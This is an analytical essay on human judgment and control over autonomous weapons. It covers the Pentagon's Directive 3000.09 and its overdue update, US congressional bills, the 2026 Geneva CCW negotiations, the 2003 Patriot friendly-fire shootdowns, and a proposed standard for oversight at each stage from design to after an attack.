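If the Pentagon applied this plan to strikes, human control during an attack would change greatly, because operators who now have to approve an action could only veto it. Embedded judgment would also matter more, because someone would have to decide beforehand in what circumstances the AI may initiate an action. But targeting also includes collecting intelligence and comparing possible targets, and an AI that orders a drone to photograph a building is much less dangerous than one that orders a strike on it. The published quotations don't make clear which actions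 the doctrine covers.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with the government's 2018 paper, which describes autonomous targeting functions in the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems. The statement may be accurate if the official was not counting older software as AI, or if the "critical" decision is the one to switch a weapon on. Either way, the directive contains no rule that makes the official's assurance binding.

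### The unfinished update of the directive

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Steerability* means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. People would mostly do this before launch. *Controllability* means being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed".

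An update that applied these definitions strictly to weapons could require both human judgment built into the weapons and human control during an attack. But "as needed" is about as flexible as "appropriate", so the Pentagon could decide that a fast or jammed weapon needs no correction until its mission is over.

One of the two questions Tan wants the update to settle is how tightly bounded a "specific target group" has to be, as in the case of the scattered tanks. A looser definition would affect embedded judgment by letting a commander authorise more targets in advance without the senior review. It would also affect control during an attack, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon would have fewer choices to make once the tanks had moved.

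The other question is what to do about AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The directive's categories apply to weapons, but Tan notes that autonomy may in future lie mainly in the network that connects them. Suppose agents search the intelligence, pick a launcher and recommend a guided missile, and an officer accepts within seconds. The missile is still semi-autonomous, because an operator formally selected its target. Senior approval, the directive's strictest check, would therefore not cover the most important machine judgment in the attack. This is already a practical concern. In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to help commanders manage battles and choose targets, while promising to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

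The deadline for the update passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Horowitz and Kahn still cited the 2023 text in mid-October. As far as is publicly known, that text therefore remains in force, including its requirement for appropriate human judgment.

Hegseth has sped up some of the checks that come before a weapon enters service. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his 28 September memo on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memo, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo affects only embedded judgment, because it doesn't change the rules on using these weapons.

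Faster reviews could save lives on bases that now face drone attacks. But many of the weapons that defend those bases are probably exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them, so the ordinary reviews are the main check on their design. Ten days may be enough to review a small variation on a familiar gun, but it is very little time to examine a new target profile and the data behind it unless lawyers have been involved since the design stage.

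Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Directive 3000.09 applies to all combatant commands, so the new one would have to follow it. The plan does not change the rules on human judgment or live control, but it could make live control harder if the number of drones grows faster than the number of operators.

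### The bills in Congress

Congress could write parts of this policy into law, and a defense secretary could not then change those parts alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The draft otherwise largely supports the Pentagon's plans to use more generative AI and AI agents. On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version that would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues.

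Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would write live control into law. The bill would require the defense secretary to ensure that operators can supervise autonomous weapons during a mission, and that commanders or operators can intervene or end the use of force. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control if the enemy jams or deceives them.

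The bill would place these duties on designers, but their purpose is to give people control during an attack. It goes further than the directive, which treats supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon. But the bill has large exceptions. All three duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a munition like Harpy with no link to an operator could argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. The bill would be stronger if it required designers to justify leaving out the link.

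Manual control of a jammed weapon would also be difficult to build. A distant drone would need either a channel that the enemy can't jam, such as a fibre-optic cable, or a setting that makes it hold fire and return when it loses contact. That setting is a human judgment built into the weapon, and it may be the only practical substitute for an operator in the cases that most worry the bill's supporters.

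Horowitz and Kahn criticise the Senate's draft from the opposite position. They say it contains dozens of pages of detailed regulation, and they think misunderstandings about AI and weapons are already affecting policy in Washington. Detailed rules could become outdated or hinder useful defensive weapons, but a short, general rule would bring back the vagueness of the word "appropriate".

In July, the Arms Control Association considered final passage uncertain, and the Senate text was still a draft in mid-October. Congress does not appear to have enacted the provisions by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass a defence bill containing them before its term ends in early January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

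## The text that states agreed in Geneva in 2026

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American armed forces, whereas the Geneva expert group has to find rules that many armed forces can accept. The group works by consensus, so any of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, it adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements are not a treaty, but a future treaty would probably start from them.

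While drafting the elements, states repeatedly disagreed about when people should exercise judgment and control. Some thought people could do so before a weapon selects its target, while others also wanted someone to be able to act afterwards.

### The Chair's question

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, asked states in March 2025 whether the law of war always requires direct control while a weapon is selecting and engaging targets. He asked whether people could sometimes exercise judgment and control more indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control people need, and when.

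The question concerned the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the group was then using. Human Rights Watch (2025) described the concept as related to the "meaningful human control" that campaigners wanted. On 1 September 2026, Sweden said the phrase was already a concession for many governments, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that morning's debate.

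The phrase appealed to states that disagreed with each other, because each could find its own position in it. "Judgement" is close to the American term, "human control" is what the campaigners asked for, and "context-appropriate" lets the required amount vary. One government can argue that the context requires an operator to watch drones over farmland, while another that wants its ships' guns to fire without approval can argue that the context makes approval impossible. A group of states noted "growing convergence" around the phrase in a working paper, *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), but states could agree on it without answering the Chair's question.

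The United States would not accept "human control" even with this qualification. In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Care describes how people behave and, unlike control, doesn't depend on what they can make a weapon do. A commander who studied the intelligence thoroughly before launching the drone would have shown care, even if the drone had no radio link. Pakistan objected in September that if care were enough, a diligent commander would meet the obligation whatever the weapon could do.

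### Which weapons the elements cover

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari quotes the agreed definition from paragraph 25 of the group's report. A lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

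Belgium and Denmark had worried that a reference to lethal force would leave out weapons that only injure people or damage things. The Chair partly answered them a few hours before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or main function, and that a weapon that can kill is covered even when its use kills nobody. The drone in the invented example therefore meets the definition even if it destroys an empty launcher. A Phalanx gun probably does too, because it can shoot down a crewed aircraft.

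A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or a specific group of targets. The Chair explained that a particular formation can be a specific group but a category cannot, a distinction much like the one in the American directive. Sending the drone to look for "launchers" therefore doesn't exclude it from the definition.

The Chair's question about timing also came up in the debate on this exemption. Brazil feared that armies could exempt a weapon just because somebody had chosen its target, even if nobody could predict the circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that a person who has determined the target has already made the critical judgment, so the moment of the strike doesn't matter. The understandings that the Chair read out on 4 September explain what a specific group is, but not how long before the strike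 a person may choose it, so they don't solve the problem of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

Sari is more concerned about the words "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated". In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. He thinks the new wording might require states to treat a sensor as part of an autonomous weapon, and give it a weapons review, just because it could supply data for an attack. It isn't clear whether states intended this.

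### From the December draft to the adopted report

The UN's disarmament office lists the group's drafts from 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, as well as the final report (UNODA, 2026).

The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required context-appropriate human judgment and control "across the lifecycle" of a weapon. It didn't specify whether people had to exercise either after activating the weapon. The July draft partly resolved this by adding that human judgment and control did not imply constant direct human control. The table shows some other changes.

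| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgment and control | Control and human judgment |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | The same | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Design and development | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
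| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Restricted | Restricted | Not mentioned |
| Legal reviews | Included | Included | Included |

### Whether a decision before launch is enough

In August 2026 the Chair suggested two linked changes to the July draft. The first would reverse the main phrase to "control and human judgment", because several states found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. The second would add a sentence allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL.

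The new word order raised the question of whether control has to be human. The United States welcomed the change because automated controls have been part of weapons for decades and can carry out people's decisions. Pakistan warned that readers might think a machine could control itself, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. It pointed out that people draw the boundary of a search area and set its time limit. In the drone example, both descriptions are true because the commander draws the boundary and the software enforces it. The word order would matter more if an army claimed that software was controlling the weapon in ways nobody had specified.

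Both sides disliked the condition about a prior determination, for opposite reasons. Pakistan and Norway read it as making a determination before activation sufficient, so that a commander who had judged in good faith that the attack was lawful would not have to exercise any further control. The United States and Israel thought it could require a specific determination, which they said existing law does not.

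Ireland proposed that people must keep the "capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". It wanted to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". Under Ireland's wording, a commander who activated the drone at 14:00 would need some way to stop it when the ceasefire began at 15:00. The Chair's sentence might have required only a lawful judgment at 14:00.

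Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, because incoming threats may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Both are good objections to requiring intervention in every engagement. But an air-defence gun may operate for hours, and its crew can switch it off between volleys even if they can't stop a particular burst. Similarly, whether anyone can stop the drone in its last few seconds of flight has little bearing on whether somebody should be able to recall it during the previous two hours.

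Finland noted that the weapon's own software could call off an attack. That would be embedded judgment, so it would work only in situations that someone had prepared the software to recognise.

Under Norway's narrower reading of Ireland's proposal, people must be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires them to make one. This reading doesn't require constant supervision, but it leaves open who must watch for the change that would make a new judgment necessary.

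Few participants asked for more than this. The ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Stop Killer Robots also accepted that constant direct control was unnecessary. Switzerland allowed for control before or during use, but insisted that a prior assessment was not enough without practical measures to carry it out. Sri Lanka came closest to demanding live control in general. It called the word "indirect" a legal loophole and argued that people need real-time control to deactivate a weapon in time.

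The adopted report requires control and human judgment, but states still interpret the requirement differently. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting the following week, at which Russia argued that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves and Austria said that humans must always remain in control.

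### The measures in paragraph 36

Governments can agree on practical steps even when they disagree about a general phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) identifies four groups of measures in paragraph 36 of the July draft. States rearranged and reworded these measures in September, but none of the deletions that Human Rights Watch later criticised removed an entire group.

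The chain-of-command measure mainly concerns embedded judgment. The December version required a responsible chain of command to operate the weapon and a human to assess the legal obligations, especially those concerning the effects of selecting and engaging targets. A commander can make this assessment before activation. The measure provides control during an attack only if someone in the chain reassesses the attack while it is under way and can act on the result.

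The United States wanted to replace the assessment of legal obligations with an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage. That assessment is more concrete because the commander would have to estimate what the drone might do. But a forecast of civilian harm would leave some legal questions open, such as whether a launcher's crew is surrendering.

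Operational limits embed human judgment in the weapon. They include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the operation. The December draft also mentioned the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. In August, the Chair suggested deleting this because "scale" already covered it. Italy supported the deletion, arguing that a cap would not be an effective control and could lead to a proliferation of systems. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted to keep the explicit reference.

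Norway's reason for this measure connects it to live control, because a weapon that needs new authorisation after a certain number of strikes gives people an opportunity to reconsider. If the drone had to stop for new authorisation after its second strike, the cap would limit the damage and also require an operator to decide whether the mission should continue.

The United States considered the draft too weak in one respect because it required only that the people responsible be *able* to limit a weapon's effects. The United States said they must actually limit those effects as far as the rules on attacks require. An army should not be able to comply by giving a drone an adjustable boundary and then setting it as wide as possible.

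A human must carry out or authorise any major change to a weapon's mission settings. This rule safeguards the human judgment built into the weapon. If the commander has limited a drone to attacking launchers, for example, the drone can't add fuel lorries to its targets by itself. The rule can also require human control during an attack. An operator who approves the drone's request to extend its search is exercising that control.

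It was hard to define how much a weapon could change its settings before a human had to approve the change. In December the draft covered settings that a weapon had "significantly" modified. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that this word worried observers at a consultation in January. A later version used "substantially". On 3 September the Chair switched to "material", which he considered less ambiguous, according to that day's United Nations transcript. An engineer could not determine from any of these words whether moving the boundary by 500 metres needs approval.

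It is also unclear when a human has to authorise the change. Türkiye's statement before the adoption, which refers to this measure as paragraph 36(d), interprets it as allowing autonomous functions within settings that a person authorised earlier, including for self-protection and navigation. This is reasonable if the drone is choosing a route around bad weather. But if the commander authorised in advance a switch from targeting launchers to targeting any military-looking vehicle, the measure would provide no control during the attack. Belgium was concerned that an employee of the manufacturer could approve a change, and wanted the authorisation to come from a human operating the system.

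The December draft required that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. An operator who orders a drone home is exercising control during an attack, whereas a timer set before launch to end the mission at 16:00 is human judgment built into the weapon. The "and/or" would let an army use only the timer, and the mission would then continue even if a ceasefire began at 15:00.

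The United States objected to the word "timely" because IHL sets no general time limits on weapons. It preferred a duty to neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once the weapon no longer served its military purpose. It also suggested a separate measure, where feasible, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. Although the United States opposed the words "human control" more strongly than any other government, this was among the clearest proposals for control during an attack.

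But the United States did not include this among the measures it considered always necessary, which were a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. People can complete all three before activating the weapon. On this view, human judgment must be built into the weapon, while human control during an attack depends on what is feasible.

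Governments also disagreed about whether the whole list was compulsory. Ireland and the ICRC wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, while the United States, Australia and South Korea saw the list as a set of examples. The Chair's August wording avoided both "must" and "should", and Norway praised it for leaving open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. This ambiguity helps states reach agreement, but it would give an officer preparing a mission very little guidance.

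### The limits that the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supported the July draft as a basis for treaty negotiations. It also proposed two further limits, both on decisions people make before activation.

One proposal would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC doubted that armies could use such weapons lawfully and feared that police forces, armed groups or criminals would use them. The ban would apparently still allow the drone to attack a crewed launcher, because the launcher triggers the strike rather than the crew.

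The other proposal would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, because the legal status of such objects is unlikely to change before the strike. The December draft included a somewhat looser version, which limited the weapons to "military objects" and a defined perimeter, but the Chair had dropped it by July.

Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on targeting people, but was willing to leave it for later negotiations. Neither ICRC proposal appears to be in the adopted elements. Both would have set stricter requirements for the human judgment built into a weapon without requiring anyone to supervise an attack.

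### What the group cut at the end

The final negotiations ran past midnight, but the report is officially dated 4 September because the Chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets talks finish late without missing a deadline. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia, the United States and other states for weakening provisions that had wide support.

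According to the group, the final version removes references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December version required states to take the rules into account in "the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's August paper describes requirements in the July draft for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. These terms were still in the revised draft of 3 September, though the Chair acknowledged that some governments did not consider them agreed terms in IHL.

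The December draft contained none of those four terms, so in that respect the final text returns to an earlier position. It loses the most compared with the July version. Deleting "design and development" is a step back from both the December and July versions.

Human Rights Watch's further claim that the final version refers only to IHL, rather than to international law as a whole, seems slightly too strong. When the Chair presented the report the following week, he said that control and human judgment were required to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the convention's preamble. Norway had said earlier that this phrase would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. The reference is still narrower than the one in July.

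Some of the duties before deployment remained. Türkiye's statement of 4 September mentions legal reviews in paragraph 37, and the Chair told the preparatory meeting that the report contains measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life. He added that these measures depend on people being able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

However, understanding a weapon is a weaker standard than being able to rely on it. Suppose testers find that only half of the drone's matches in a rural district are right. They understand the drone well, but the duty to understand it sets no minimum for accuracy. A requirement of adequate reliability would at least have made officials justify that accuracy rate. Without traceability, a state could also have less reason to record which sensor reading or software version led to a strike, and reviewers would then find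 it harder to correct any fault.

The ban on using unsuitable weapons partly makes up for this. The July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and Türkiye still listed that paragraph among the mandatory ones on 4 September. A commander could not lawfully send the unreliable drone over the rural district if the commander could not limit its effects there. But the ban applies when somebody uses the weapon. The deleted wording would have put more pressure on the weapon's designers, who can correct a bad target profile more easily than a commander can.

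The cuts therefore mainly removed text on embedded judgment, although many states were relying on decisions made before activation to justify less control afterwards. The United States has its own detailed testing rules, so the deletion may change little for American weapons. It matters more for a country that has no such rules or that buys a weapon without seeing the test results.

The removal of ethical considerations also affects commanders. The December draft had mentioned such considerations alongside the human assessment of legal obligations. That was the part of the text that most obviously allowed for reasons not to attack a lawful target, such as the half-dressed soldier whom Orwell spared.

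### The Review Conference in November

At the Review Conference, the convention's members decide what to do next. The expert group recommended that they endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue.

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate a treaty from the group's text, including 66 members of the convention. After the September session, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, or about 55%. Under the consensus rule, this majority could not overrule the other members. Türkiye opposed using the elements as a basis for a legally binding instrument, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria warned that further discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the disputes left over from the last week of drafting.

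The conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 and gave the experts until 2028 to draw up an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Governments can therefore help draft rules on human control until then without agreeing that any of them will bind their armed forces.

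## What a standard covering both would have to require

Experts in Geneva are drafting an instrument that could contain rules for human judgment built into weapons, for human control during an attack, or for both. In 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. These cases are a good test of whether one kind of rule would be enough, because official inquiries examined both the software and the people using it.

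### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, its main task was to protect troops from ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriots destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged. But American batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

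On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, lists eight contributing factors.

People had made several of the mistakes before the Tornado appeared on the radar. Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the criteria were so broad that the Tornado's descent fitted them. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the radio signals that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the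 Patriot batteries.

Other factors affected the decision to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The crew also had poor information about the surrounding airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification system had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

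After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Nathan White.

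US Central Command described the decision differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command post then ordered two missiles launched. Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a review of both shootdowns, and his team read the inquiries' documents, so his more detailed account deserves weight. But it's unclear from the published evidence whether the officer meant to fire.

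### Which rules would have saved the aircraft

| Rule | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria must fit the local threat | Would probably have saved it | Uncertain, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile |
| Testers must check for radar interference | No effect | Might have saved it |
| A person must approve each shot | No effect, because the crew decided to fire | Would have saved it on Hawley's account, but not on Central Command's |
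| The person approving must also have outside information and practice with false alarms | Would have made the mistake less likely | Might have saved it |

A rule that a person must approve each shot would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew met that rule. A stricter rule might have, depending on how much time the crew had. The British summary gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute might have been enough to ask a neighbouring unit about the track, but ten seconds would not have been.

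Better design alone could probably have saved the Tornado, but preventing every such accident through design is much harder. The Defense Science Board (2005), a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions among about 60 Patriot units. It put the number of possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, two shootdowns would mean an error rate of one in a million. To show in advance that the rate was below that, testers would need about three million independent trials without a mistake.

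The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not airspace with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended more operator control, better identification equipment, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. An Army briefing from 2003 went further and advised crews to run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

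Relying on live approval alone would also have been dangerous. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriots fire only with its specific permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

There is therefore a good case for rules on both kinds of involvement, but having both is not enough unless someone checks how they work together. In Hawley's account, the standby order was a form of live control that commanders added to an automatic weapon. It meant that an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer who gave the order to get ready either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

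### Why two safeguards do not simply multiply

Suppose the drone's software in the invented example produces 100 false matches, and tests have shown that its operator catches 80% of mistakes. More wrong strikes could get through than the 20 that this rate implies, because the tests may have used mostly obvious mistakes, such as buses and barns. Some of the 100 false matches will be lookalikes, such as lorries under camouflage netting, which the operator finds much harder to recognise.

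| | False matches | Share the operator catches | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 60 | 80% | 12 |
| Lookalikes | 40 | 10% | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 52% | 48 |

The correct formula is

P(wrong strike) = P(false match) × P(operator misses it, given that the software was fooled)

The last term is often much larger than the operator's error rate on ordinary pictures, because what fools software can also fool people. In the Tornado's case, the missing identification signal misled both the software and the crew. In the F/A-18's case, two batteries and a command post agreed, but their agreement was worth little because they all made the same mistake.

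For the same reason, better software may help less than engineers expect. Suppose an update removes 50 of the 60 obvious mistakes and none of the lookalikes. False matches fall from 100 to 50, but wrong strikes fall only from 48 to 38. The operator is as careful as before but now catches just 24% of the false matches. If the engineers had removed the 40 lookalikes instead, there would have been only 12 wrong strikes. Engineers should therefore concentrate on the mistakes that operators are least able to catch.

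An army can also give the operator evidence that the software didn't use. If a side view from a second drone let the operator catch 50% of the lookalikes instead of 10%, the number of wrong strikes would fall from 48 to 32.

Testers can measure the last term of the formula only by trying the weapon and its operators together on objects that the software has already misclassified. Hawley (2007) reports that tests of Patriot had revealed its misclassification problem years before the war. Officials assumed that operators would compensate for the problem but never tested whether they could, and the information did not reach the crews' training.

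Such a test can be small. If operators reject all of 30 different lookalikes, testers can be about 95% confident that the operators would reject at least 90% of similar ones. The operators would have to work under realistic conditions. The general who asked for Hawley's review described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", so those conditions would have to include long periods in which nothing happens.

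### A standard for each stage

A standard that specified who makes each judgment, as Trabucco wants, could look like this:

| Stage | Who decides, and on what evidence | Limits | Record | What triggers a new review or a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A named official approves the target profile and confidence threshold, using error rates for each setting | Only targets that the sensors can tell apart from civilian objects | Training data, labels, threshold and the reasons for them | A change to the software, data or target profile |
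| Testing and weapons review | An official who does not work for the developer, using tests of the weapon and its operators together | Approved places, targets and conditions; a maximum rate of wrong strikes | All results, including a list of known failures | New enemy tactics, a new setting, or more mistakes in service than in tests |
| Mission planning and activation | The commander, using current intelligence and the list of known failures | Area, duration, number of strikes, and longest time without a link | Settings, age of the intelligence and expected civilian harm | Intelligence that is too old, or conditions outside the approval |
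| Attack | The operator, using the weapon's sensors and outside information | A maximum number of weapons per operator; only the commander may loosen the mission's limits | What the screen showed, what the operator did, and when the link failed | A ceasefire, a lost link, an unexplained strike, or alerts arriving faster than the operator can check them |
| After the attack | An investigator from outside the unit, using the records | A deadline for reporting | Findings, which go to designers, reviewers and other commanders | A wrong strike of unknown cause suspends similar missions |

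Directive 3000.09 already covers much of the design and testing stages. But it doesn't limit how long a weapon may run without a communications link, or how many weapons one person may supervise.

The list of known failures matters most because it connects the stages. Designers and testers can use it to tell commanders where a weapon is unreliable, and commanders and operators can use it to report failures the tests missed. Hawley argues that American weapons programmes are bad at passing information back. He compares them to an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials settle the requirements at the start and do most of the serious testing when it is too late to change the design.

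The standard also needs a rule on when good design can replace live control. It could require an operator who can stop the weapon, unless the official who approves the weapon can show that it is very unlikely to hit something unlawful even without an operator, and that circumstances are unlikely to change in a way that would make the attack wrong while nobody can intervene. The CAPTOR mine in deep water could probably qualify for this exception, but Harpy, on a nine-hour flight over land, usually would not.

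### The standard applied to a drone and a ship's gun

The drone's reviewer would first look at where the army wants to use it. In the rural district, the drone makes about 20 false matches for every 19 correct ones. If 40% of the false matches are lookalikes and the operator catches mistakes as well as in the table above, about ten wrong strikes would get through. Even if the operator approved all 19 correct matches, only about 66% of the strikes would hit real targets. If the army wants at least 90% of strikes to be right, the reviewer should reject the drone for this district, even with an operator watching.

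On the closed military road, 98% of the drone's matches are correct before the operator checks any of them. The reviewer could approve the drone there, provided it stops attacking after 15 minutes without a link. The commander might then limit it to two strikes and assign one operator to five drones.

Suppose jamming cuts the link at 14:50 and the two sides agree a ceasefire at 15:00. The drone's operators can't call it off, but under the 15-minute rule it will stop attacking at 15:05 instead of 16:00. It could still break the ceasefire during those five minutes, and the reviewer would have to decide whether that risk was acceptable. The enemy could also exploit the rule by jamming the link to protect its launchers.

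A gun like the Phalanx needs different rules. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the gun can start hitting it 1.5 kilometres away, the crew would have five seconds before impact, too little time to approve each burst. Hawley accepts that defences against large missile attacks must be highly automated, and warns that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed.

For the gun, the most important human decision is when to switch on automatic mode. The standard could let the captain or a named deputy do this if there is evidence of an attack, after checking for friendly and civilian aircraft nearby. It could set limits on the directions in which the gun may fire, the minimum speed of a target, and how long automatic mode may last before somebody has to renew it. A sailor would need a switch that stops the gun at once, and the crew would return the gun to manual mode when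 the attack ended or a friendly helicopter approached. The screen would have to show what each command will do, so that nobody could fire the gun by mistake when ordering it to get ready.

Approval for one setting should not automatically carry over to another. According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Near-complete automation was reasonable for that mission but not for the crowded air over Iraq. A gun that is safe to leave in automatic mode during an attack on the open sea could be very dangerous near an airport.

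### Cummings's alternative: certification

In her Technology and Society article, Cummings proposes replacing meaningful human control with two layers of certification. A senior person certifies the target, and the military and the manufacturer prove that the weapon can outperform people. She wants international standards for this proof, including protection against hacking. She would also end American weapons makers' immunity from liability for battlefield accidents.

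Certification has an advantage over a vague requirement for human control because a weapon can fail certification. Patriot crews had to keep "positive human control" of their weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. Hawley complains that officials considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

However, certification depends on what the testers choose to measure. Patriot was very good at hitting ballistic missiles, but a certificate based on that would not have shown how it handled friendly aircraft. Cummings herself acknowledged in 2019 that engineers could not predict when image-recognition software would make a mistake. Such software has improved since, but Shaya's experiments with unfamiliar sites show that the problem is not solved.

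Cummings wants the weapon to be better than people at identifying targets, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement. A jammed drone that keeps attacking after a ceasefire would probably fail her test, because a soldier with a radio would stop. A two-part standard would measure how well the weapon and its operator perform together, rather than whether the weapon alone outperforms people.

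Testing the weapon and its operator together is better for most weapons now available. Testers could compare a drone alone, people alone, and the drone with an operator on the same difficult cases. If the operator made the results worse, the army would have good evidence for removing that person from routine targeting decisions. It might still need somebody who could recall the drone, because test pictures can't cover events such as a ceasefire.

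### Who answers for a wrong strike

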